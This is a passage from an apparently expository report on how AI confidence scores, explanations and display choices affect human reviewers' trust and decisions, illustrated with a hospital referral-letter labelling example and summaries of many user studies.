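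Under the cost rule, severe errors can also justify full review. If an error costs the hospital 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.993 and every letter goes to a clerk. If clerks catch 70% of errors, the total cost is 52,400, compared with 70,400 when they review only 400 letters.

Even a very high score may not remove the need for review, because such scores are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted labels is wrong, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. When a missed case of cancer could be fatal, reading every letter may be more sensible than trusting an untested score of 0.999.

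The main objection to full review is that it can overload reviewers. The calculation above assumes that clerks catch 70% of the errors in the letters they read, whether they read 400 or 1,000. If the catch rate fell to 40% with the larger pile, about 95 errors would remain, compared with 68 when clerks carefully read only the doubtful letters. Full review would then be the worse policy however expensive each error was, because it would leave more errors and also cost more. The two policies leave the same number of errors when the catch rate under full review is about 57%, so full review leaves fewer errors only if reviewers can stay above that rate.

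Between these two policies, the hospital can require review for every "routine" label, where an error does the most harm, and use the score to decide which "urgent" labels to check. Or a clerk can read every letter but spend more time on those with low scores. Suppose a quick look at each of the 600 letters in the top band costs 2 and catches 40% of the errors, while the other 400 letters get the full review. About 56 errors would remain, 12 fewer than without the quick look. The quick looks would cost 1,200 in total, so they are worthwhile if each missed error costs more than 100.

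## Whether people's trust and decisions follow the score

The cost calculations for the hospital used a fixed catch rate for the clerks. But seeing the score could change that rate, for example if clerks read a letter more carefully when it has 0.60 printed beside it than when it has 0.95. We need to ask separately whether people's trust rises and falls with the score, whether they notice when the score is wrong, and whether their final decisions improve.

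In most experiments trust follows the score, but people seldom notice that a score is wrong, and their decisions improve only some of the time. Many of these experiments did not use a language model. Some researchers wrote the AI's advice in advance to control how often it was right, and others used a conventional classifier, which outputs only a label and a probability. People may well react to a score the same way whatever program produced it, but a language model also writes persuasive text around its answer, and that text affects trust too.

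### Whether trust moves with the score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with advice from an AI model. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were more likely to trust the model's prediction when its confidence score was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%.

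Doctors also react to scores, though perhaps more to low ones than to high ones. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from an image classifier that was right 81% of the time. When the classifier's score was below 90%, the clinicians' trust was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no score. Their agreement was 0.19 points lower, and they took longer to make a diagnosis. Scores of 90% or more did not raise trust by a statistically reliable amount, although the abstract says they raised it substantially. The clinicians always saw the advice without scores first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

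Phrases have a similar effect to numbers, but readers do not treat them as evenly spaced steps. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer after different introductory phrases. The share was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between mild doubt and mild confidence is very large. If a model writes "I'm not completely sure" on answers that are right 70% of the time, readers who respond like this will disregard most of them.

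People's trust and decisions don't always follow the score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended a good deal on the quality of the explanation. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with answers from language models, found that showing uncertainty for individual words increased people's agreement with the AI.

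A general warning lowers trust without identifying which answers to doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of using language models for health information on 500 people. Trust fell, particularly when the warning was about health risks, but people became no more confident in deciding when to rely on the models. Those who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, and they also became no more confident in making that decision.

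### What readers infer from an explanation

Chat systems usually do not show a score, so users have to judge an answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For each answer, the researchers computed a score from the model's probability for the chosen option or for "true".

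The participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not these scores, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of scores, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, less often than on an ordinary selection of questions.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations and greatly overestimated how often the answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o mini. The models' own scores reached 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 on the same answers. The software could therefore have warned readers about many of the doubtful answers, but the explanations did not. People who considered themselves knowledgeable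 about a topic were not reliably better at judging answers about it.

The second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the models' wording (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) and the length of their explanations (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while a statement with no explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine.

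People's confidence rose as the wording expressed more certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation. Long explanations contain reasons that a careful reader could check, but on average the extra text did not help participants recognise errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording independently of the model's score, so "I am sure" was no sign that an answer was right.

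Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the score. They reanalyzed the responses they had already collected, keeping only those in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low score. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately for all three models. The gap between people's estimates and the models' own scores narrowed but did not close.

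The findings come from old models and a selection of past responses, not a working system. People who saw "I am not sure" only on doubtful answers might take the phrase more seriously over time, or they might stop noticing it. The effect of length probably depends more on the readers than on the model, so there is less reason to expect it to have disappeared with newer models.

Newer models also produce long reasoning before they answer, and some systems show it to the user. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and, calculated from the published figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. When a second model added an argument for the answer, acceptance rose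 to 75% for right answers and 58% for wrong ones.

The paper concludes that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Its evidence is less clear-cut, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. The study was also small, with five groups of 25 people who each judged eight answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives a more direct example. Seeing an explanation after the AI's answer made people more confident, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

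### Whether people notice a miscalibrated score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 126 people photographs and asked whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score beside it, and then made a final choice. The suggestions came from a script that was right 70% of the time in every group. The three groups of 42 people differed only in the confidence scores they saw, which averaged 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average.

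After ten practice photographs without feedback, the researchers asked participants whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. In the underconfident group 29% answered correctly, and in the overconfident group 26% did, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right. The three groups reported similar trust in the AI.

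They probably could not have done better, since nobody told them which suggestions were correct. Even with feedback, ten cases would have been too few, because an AI that is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. The hospital's clerks would have the same problem, because nobody tells them which of the labels they accepted were wrong.

Inaccurate confidence scores changed how people used the AI's advice. In the 30 photographs after the practice round, people adopted the advice 40% of the time with deflated scores, 57% with calibrated scores and 70% with inflated scores. People who saw inflated scores accepted more wrong advice, and people who saw deflated scores rejected more correct advice. Seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with calibrated scores, but by only 7.2 points with inflated scores and 6.5 with deflated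 ones.

Fregosi and colleagues found that people's ratings of advice depended far more on its confidence label than on whether the label fitted the advice. Participants solved logic puzzles with advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and rated how useful each piece was on a four-point scale. The average rating was 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. The difference was much smaller between advice whose label fitted (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one), which averaged 2.21, and advice whose label did not, which averaged 2.09. The researchers suggest that people may have noticed the mismatch without being able to say what was wrong.

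### Telling people that the score is wrong

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues tested a possible remedy, telling people about the miscalibration. Before the practice round, participants read that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During practice they also learned whether each of their final answers was correct, and at the end they saw how accurate the AI had been.

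Far more people now recognised the problem, 76% in the underconfident group and 74% in the overconfident group, but their decisions were hardly any better. Accuracy gains were 7.0 points in the underconfident group and 8.0 in the overconfident group, neither reliably different from the gains in the first experiment. The calibrated group gained 12.5 points.

In the overconfident group, people followed less wrong advice than before, but they also rejected more correct advice, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its scores. They rated their trust in the answers at 4.4 on average, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was right just as often. It would have been more sensible to subtract about 10 points from each score and keep using the advice.

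The wording of the statement may have made this worse. Its example of an overconfident AI gave 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the scores in the experiment were only 10 points too high. People who took the example literally would have corrected too much. A more exact statement, such as "this system's scores are about 10 points too high", might therefore not have the same effect. An organisation that can calculate such a correction can also apply it to the scores before anyone sees them.

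### How the score affects reviewers' confidence in themselves

Some proposals for dividing work between people and AI accept the answer of whichever is more confident. This works only if people's self-confidence is independent of the AI's score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that it is not. They asked 270 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person did 40 cases alone, then 40 with a conventional classifier, then 40 more alone. The classifier was right 80% of the time and its scores averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated.

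While people worked with the classifier, their confidence in their own answers moved towards its average score. Many became more confident, and some whose confidence had started above that average became less confident. Part of the change remained in the final 40 cases, when they no longer had the classifier.

Participants' accuracy did not change, and without help they were right only about 64% of the time. During the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the classifier, so moving closer to its score took their confidence further from their own accuracy. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17, but by the last round the correlation was 0.03.

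Feedback after every case weakened the effect. It made no clear difference whether people made the final decision or only watched the AI decide. Everyone in the experiment worked with the classifier, so practice could explain some of the change in confidence, but it does not obviously explain why some people became less confident.

Confidence in a joint decision follows the score even more closely. Among participants who received the classifier's prediction as advice, average confidence in the final answer was within 3 points of the classifier's average, compared with 8 points for their initial answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind, with people about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions on a seven-point scale when the AI expressed high rather than low certainty. Their confidence differed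 by only about 0.14 points depending on whether the advice was correct.

Suppose the hospital asks its clerks to mark the letters they feel unsure about, so that a nurse can read those too and catch errors that the model's score misses. If a clerk feels sure about a letter partly because the screen showed 0.95, the clerk's judgment will partly repeat the model's score, and the nurse will see fewer of the errors in high-scoring letters.

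### Whether final decisions improve

In the experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people trusted predictions more when the score was higher, but their decisions did not get more accurate. Palod and colleagues say this is because people could not tell which predictions with the same score were right. The hospital's clerks would have the same problem, because even a calibrated score does not show which labels in its band are wrong.

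Steyvers and colleagues also found no improvement. For the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after judging the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model. Participants got 51% right compared with GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% right compared with PaLM 2's 47%. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. Matching the wording to the score helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they did not know enough about the subjects to replace those answers with better ones.

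The breast-cancer study reported that high scores made clinicians less accurate and attributed this to over-reliance, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores than with no scores, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. With low scores, accuracy was 8.7 points lower than with no scores, but the paper reports that difference as not significant. It is odd for the much smaller of two differences from the same analysis to be the significant one. The comparison also mixes the effect of the score with the difficulty of the images, because a classifier tends to give difficult images low scores.

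Other experiments have found that confidence information helps. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions. Most of them could see answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When those answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer of the search engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically reliable.

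The largest improvement came in a study of logic puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues had 184 members of the public answer 20 multiple-choice puzzles alone and then again with scripted advice. The advice was right for half of the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study solved about 26% without help. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label fitted the advice, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

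The misleading labels led some people to accept wrong advice and others to reject correct advice. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right at first, the odds of giving up the correct answer were 0.14 with a low-confidence label and 0.46 with a high-confidence one. When the AI was right and the person had been wrong at first, the odds of sticking with the wrong answer were 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one, so most of them ignored correct advice when it was labeled low-confidence.

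Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of decision support with 108 people who answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes. Each person answered a question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one kind of support. According to the published counts, before they saw any support, people abandoned 94 of 203 correct answers when the AI was wrong and corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers when it was right. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, although accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 78%.

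One group also saw the AI's confidence level next to their own. Their accuracy improved by a statistically reliable amount and they engaged more with the advice, but their trust in the system did not rise. This is evidence that a score can improve decisions without first increasing trust, though the group had only 18 people. The paper's abstract and results section differ on which other kinds of support improved accuracy, but both list confidence levels among those that did.

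*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when AI advice included confidence scores than when it didn't. So clinicians can benefit from a score, although the breast-cancer study found no sign of this.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the main experiments in which people received advice with confidence expressed as a score or in words. The figures for people alone and AI alone are approximate, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

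| Experiment | Source of the advice | People alone | AI alone | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, incomes | Prediction model | – | – | No improvement |
| Steyvers and colleagues, exam questions | Language models | 35% | 47–52% | No improvement |
| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | Fictional search engine with a language model | – | – | More accurate with first-person hedges |
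| Li and colleagues, photographs | Script | 65% | 70% | Gain of 12 points with calibrated scores, about 7 with others |
| Fregosi and colleagues, logic puzzles | Script | 26% | 50% | Gain of 20 points with fitting labels, 2 with misleading ones |
| Rezaeian and colleagues, ultrasound images | Image classifier | – | 81% | Unclear |
| Chen and colleagues, meals | Meal-planning system | 65% | 78% | More accurate |

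Much of the difference comes from people's own knowledge. Suppose one of the hospital's clerks, working alone, would label 85% of letters correctly in every score band. After recalibration, the bands have scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. If the clerk follows the model in the top band and uses their own judgement in the other three, 570 + 340 = 910 of the 1,000 labels will be right. Always following the model would give 842 correct labels and always ignoring it would give 850, so using the score this way gives the clerk at least 60 more correct labels a week.

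Now suppose a new clerk would get only half of the labels right alone. This clerk does not do better than the model in any band, so the best policy is to accept every label, whatever its score. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were in roughly this position. In earlier research, people without specialist knowledge had scored 35% on similar questions, so even a low-confidence answer from the model was often more likely to be right than their own.

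The people who judged city photographs were in a much better position, with an average accuracy of 65% without help. If the calibrated group started near that level, its gain of 11.9 points took it to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. People evidently recognised some buildings and streets that the AI got wrong. A low confidence score can help a reviewer who is able to contribute something the AI lacks.

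Miscalibration also does more harm when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If the hospital's scores were all 10 points too high, the first clerk would see 0.90 on the second band, accept the model's labels there, and get 160 labels right instead of 170. The new clerk would lose nothing, because accepting every label would still be the best policy. In the photograph experiment, people were 65% accurate on their own, which was between the average displayed scores of 60% and 70%. Someone who compared their own accuracy with the displayed score would have preferred their own judgement in the underconfident group and the AI's in the other two, even though the AI was equally accurate in all three.

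"Calibrated" also means different things in these experiments. In the photograph experiment, it meant that the average score matched the AI's overall accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues applied it to individual puzzles, calling advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In the terms used here, that is perfect discrimination, which no real score achieves. Their comparison of 20 points with 2 therefore shows how much a perfectly informative label helps compared with a misleading one. A hospital that recalibrates its scores should expect a much smaller improvement. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty between the two sets could account for part of the gap.

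Exaggerated scores may sometimes help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes made more accurate decisions when the AI's confidence was overstated. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, for example, people were right 37% of the time alone and only 50% after seeing the AI's answers, even though they knew it had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Inflated scores might have persuaded them to accept more of its advice, but would also have made its errors more convincing. An organisation that relied on inflated scores would also be misleading its own reviewers about the risk.

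Feedback helped people see that a score was wrong and kept their confidence in themselves closer to their actual accuracy, but in the photograph experiment it coincided with a loss of trust in good advice. That experiment gave feedback on only ten cases, along with a written warning, so we can't infer from it what months of feedback would do. In many real jobs, feedback is late and incomplete. The hospital might hear about a patient whose urgent letter waited too long, but is much less likely to hear about a routine patient who received an early appointment.

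Most of the tasks were short, and participants lost at most a small bonus for a mistake. A clerk who could face a complaint, or a doctor who could miss a tumour, may reject more advice than someone guessing which city a photograph shows, but a clerk with hundreds of letters to read may accept more. Only the breast-cancer study in the table tested professionals on something close to their own work, and it did so online, without the pressure of a clinic.

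Broader research on human-AI teams fits the explanation based on people's own knowledge. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The average includes experiments with and without displayed confidence, so it doesn't show whether a score helps. The results do suggest that a hospital should measure how accurately its clerks label letters without the model before expecting them to improve on the model's labels.

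## Choosing what reviewers see and how they review

Under the cost rule, the hospital's clerks review 400 letters a week, and the hospital has to decide what they see on screen. It can show the score as a number, a word or a colour, or show something more specific, such as the model's record on similar letters. It can show the label immediately or only after the clerk has formed a view. It also has to decide who should review the letters and whether every reviewer should see the same score.

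### A number, a word or a colour

People disagree about what a confidence score of 0.80 measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but the differences matter because a clerk who thinks 0.80 means "already checked" has no reason to read the letter.

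The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most participants also saw whether the chatbot's confidence was high or low. This appeared as a plain label, as a percentage (85% or 30%), in a more prominent speech bubble, or in the wording of the answer next to some source icons. On average, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. This small gap did not reliably depend on the format.

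In the experiment, participants trusted plain labels slightly more than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed exact. The experiment measured opinions of one answer, not decisions, so it gives a hospital little reason to prefer either format.

A coloured band is a more visible form of label. In the experiment, people liked the speech bubble, the format closest to a coloured band, a little less than the plain label. Some readers cannot tell red from green, and a band hides the differences between the scores inside it. If the hospital made every score above 0.75 green, its clerks could not distinguish letters at 0.95 from those at 0.80, which contain four times as many errors per letter.

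Two more experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* did measure decisions. In the first, 100 people solved visual puzzles, most of them with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People without the AI solved 24.6%, and people who saw its answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Those who also saw the AI's probability for each option did best and found their display the clearest, but they were not reliably more accurate than people who saw only the answer.

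In the second experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. The probabilities did not help. People answered 47.0% of questions correctly when they saw them, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. With an explanation written by a language model, they answered 72.5% correctly. When the AI was wrong, people with the explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without it.

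This result is more favourable to explanations than most earlier ones, but each group had only 20 people. The result may differ because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. A referral letter often does too, so a short reason that the clerk can check against the letter may help more than a second decimal place on the score.

### The record on similar cases

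The hospital could also tell clerks how often the model has been right, either overall or on letters like the one on the screen. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in an experiment with 272 people, who judged from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked without a model's help. The other four saw the answers of a conventional classifier, which was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Of those four groups, one also saw the classifier's overall accuracy, another saw its confidence in each answer, and a third saw its accuracy on similar people.

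To find the accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the classifier's errors. The tree groups people by details such as age, education and working hours. For each new case, participants saw the classifier's accuracy for that person's group, for example 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

The table shows each group's average share of correct decisions. Its other columns, calculated from the published coefficients, give the odds that people accepted the classifier's answer, relative to people who saw only the answer.

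| What people saw | Correct decisions | Odds of accepting a right answer | Odds of accepting a wrong answer with a low score or poor record | Odds of accepting a wrong answer with a high score or good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
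| Answer and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Knowing the overall accuracy hardly improved decisions. It made people accept more answers, but the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. We would expect this, since the figure is the same for every case. People who saw either the confidence score or the record on similar cases did reliably better than people without AI, but the difference between the two formats is too small to favour either.

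Both formats also misled people. The researchers had chosen the eight wrong answers so that four came with a low score and a poor record on similar cases, and four with a high score and a good record. People shown either format rejected more of the first four than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the other four. On those other four, the record seems to have misled people less than the score did, but the difference was not statistically reliable. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a medical article by several of the same researchers, describes the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which these results do not really support.

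Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to trust the figures. The hospital's clerks would not get this feedback.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested whether it helps to tell people how an AI behaves on particular groups of cases. In one task, these descriptions raised overall accuracy, but mainly because people relied more on the AI in cases outside those groups. In a task with satellite images, they made no overall difference.

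If the hospital has recalibrated its scores separately for children and adults, a letter's score is the same number as the model's record on similar letters. Showing the record then only helps explain what the score means, since "Of 100 checked letters like this one, 80 had the right label" is harder to misread than "confidence 0.80". But the hospital has to define "like this one" broadly enough to include enough checked letters. If the model was right on 16 of 20 letters from a small clinic, its true accuracy there could be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%.

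### Sources and marked passages

A clerk who doubts a label needs to find the part of the letter that shows whether it is right. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted sources for the same purpose, as evidence they could check themselves. But one said she would probably skip them when in a rush, and some had found links to pages that did not exist. The interviewees preferred to see the exact excerpt the chatbot had used. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which checking sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, although other studies have found that people often do not open the links.

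When the source is a referral letter, the screen can show the sentence the label is based on, such as "the mole has doubled in size since March", and software can confirm that the sentence appears in the letter. This does not protect against a model that quotes one sentence accurately but misses a more important one.

Marking doubtful passages is more useful in long texts, where most of the content may be right, but it can make readers too suspicious. Warren and colleagues mention a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

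In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that picks out words, sentences or relations between statements that may be wrong and ranks them by how much they need checking. For each one, it describes the possible problem and suggests how to check it. To score words, sentences and longer passages, the researchers trained an estimator on about 7,000 passages that another language model had labelled as supported or not with the help of web searches.

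In their experiment, 18 people checked two long answers written by a small language model, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could check only five statements in each answer before passing it on to an imaginary teammate. They used an average of 1.75 of the five checks on statements that turned out to be correct with the simple labels, but only 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate about what they had checked and what remained uncertain.

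Participants correctly judged 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the group was so small that this difference could easily be chance. U-Lens helped people decide where to look, but it is less clear that it helped them judge what was true. The two displays also differed in several ways, so we cannot tell whether the ranking, the finer marks or the explanations were responsible for U-Lens's advantage.

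Some participants neglected the unmarked text. One said he would never check a sentence the system had not marked, even if it contained an error. This problem does not show up in the number of wasted checks, which includes only statements people chose to check. If the hospital marks sentences in summaries of patient histories, it should therefore ask clerks to check an unmarked sentence now and then.

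### Whether the reviewer judges first

A clerk who sees the label first may look for reasons to agree with it when reading the letter. The system can instead hide the label until the clerk has chosen "urgent" or "routine".

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives some reason to do this. In five experiments, the researchers asked a total of 3,132 people difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. According to a summary by IBM, there were six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers had picked questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

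In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people with access to the AI were much more confident than people working alone but were right less often (9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5%). The effect persisted when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

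When correct answers earned money and wrong ones cost money, people followed the AI less and answered more accurately. In two of the three experiments with such payments, they also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without the AI.

These questions were obscure, and the AI was nearly always wrong, unlike the hospital's model, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about referral letters. The reluctance to say "I don't know" is more relevant, because the hospital wants its clerks to pass difficult letters to a nurse. People without AI were much more willing to say it, and a clerk who has not yet seen the label is in roughly the same position. Letting clerks answer "can't tell" before the label appears might preserve some of that willingness, although the experiments did not test this.

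Judging first also has a drawback, because people tend to stick to their first answer. In the staged experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation. Participants rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5. With each additional point, the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by 42%.

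Their accuracy with the AI's help stayed far below the AI's past record of 76%. People also did worse than the AI in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), where they judged skin images for cancer before seeing its prediction. They were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 80% of the time.

Everyone in these two experiments gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so neither experiment shows what would have happened if the AI's answer had appeared at once. In the 100-person experiment with the same type of puzzle, the AI's answer was visible from the start, and people came close to the AI's accuracy of 60%. This hints that people use advice more when they have not already committed to an answer, but it is only a rough comparison because that AI was less accurate and the puzzles themselves were different.

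If so, the better order depends on how likely the label is to be correct. In the hospital's two lowest bands, the labels are right 50% and 60% of the time, so a clerk who keeps a reasonable first answer loses little. In the top band, a clerk who does the same will often replace a correct label with a wrong one.

### Who reviews

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it can also keep them from accepting correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years of experience on average, to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw the AI's advice and could revise their rating. The AI was wrong in five cases, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

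Dermatologists changed to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They kept the right answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. According to the published counts, their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. Accepting all the AI's advice would have raised it to 79%.

The scoring somewhat understates how much the dermatologists changed their minds. The researchers counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so someone who moved from "benign" to "not sure" about a malignant lesion was still marked wrong. They also varied the AI's displayed rating at random, so it couldn't help the dermatologists tell which advice to doubt. A calibrated score might have persuaded them more often.

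Less experienced doctors can have the opposite problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast imaging cases, presented as written reports. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

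| Residents | Right decision with a reasonable estimate | Right decision with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the cancer cases, the junior residents' share of correct decisions fell from 92% to 48%. The senior residents also noticed more often that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents.

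Each group had only ten people. Nobody worked without an estimate, so the drop among junior residents could partly reflect the loss of helpful advice as well as the harm from misleading advice. All the senior residents had completed a rotation in breast radiology, so we cannot separate the effect of that training from that of extra years.

Suppose the hospital's clerks corrected 45% of the wrong labels they read, as the junior residents did, and a team of senior nurses corrected 89%. The 400 letters below the threshold contain 128 errors. About 100 of the hospital's 158 errors would remain after the clerks' review, and about 44 after the nurses'. If each error costs 100, the nurses would be worth paying up to 14 more per letter than the clerks. Real rates would differ, but a large difference in skill can justify a more expensive reviewer.

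The two groups of doctors differed in experience, but the dermatologists also made a judgment before seeing the advice, while the residents read the estimate along with the case. Some of the dermatologists' resistance may therefore have come from judging first. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience followed the AI slightly less, but those with up to five years of experience gained no more from it than the others.

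Because experts are reluctant to follow advice, the hospital can give them the letters with the lowest confidence scores. The model's label is least useful for those letters, so ignoring it does little harm.

### Fitting the score to the reader

So far every reviewer has seen the same score. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that overstated confidence sometimes helps, which suggests adjusting the score for each reviewer.

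Suppose a clerk would label 75% of letters correctly alone, but takes 10 points off every confidence score. For the 200 letters in the 0.80 band, the clerk treats the score as 0.70, relies on their own judgement and gets 150 right. If the screen showed 0.90, the clerk would treat it as 0.80, accept the labels and get 160 right.

A second clerk is right 85% of the time alone and takes scores at face value. This clerk would ignore labels marked 0.80 and get 170 right, but would accept the same labels marked 0.90 and get only 160 right. The higher score therefore hurts the second clerk as much as it helps the first. It helps the first clerk only until that clerk notices that labels marked 0.90 are wrong one time in five.

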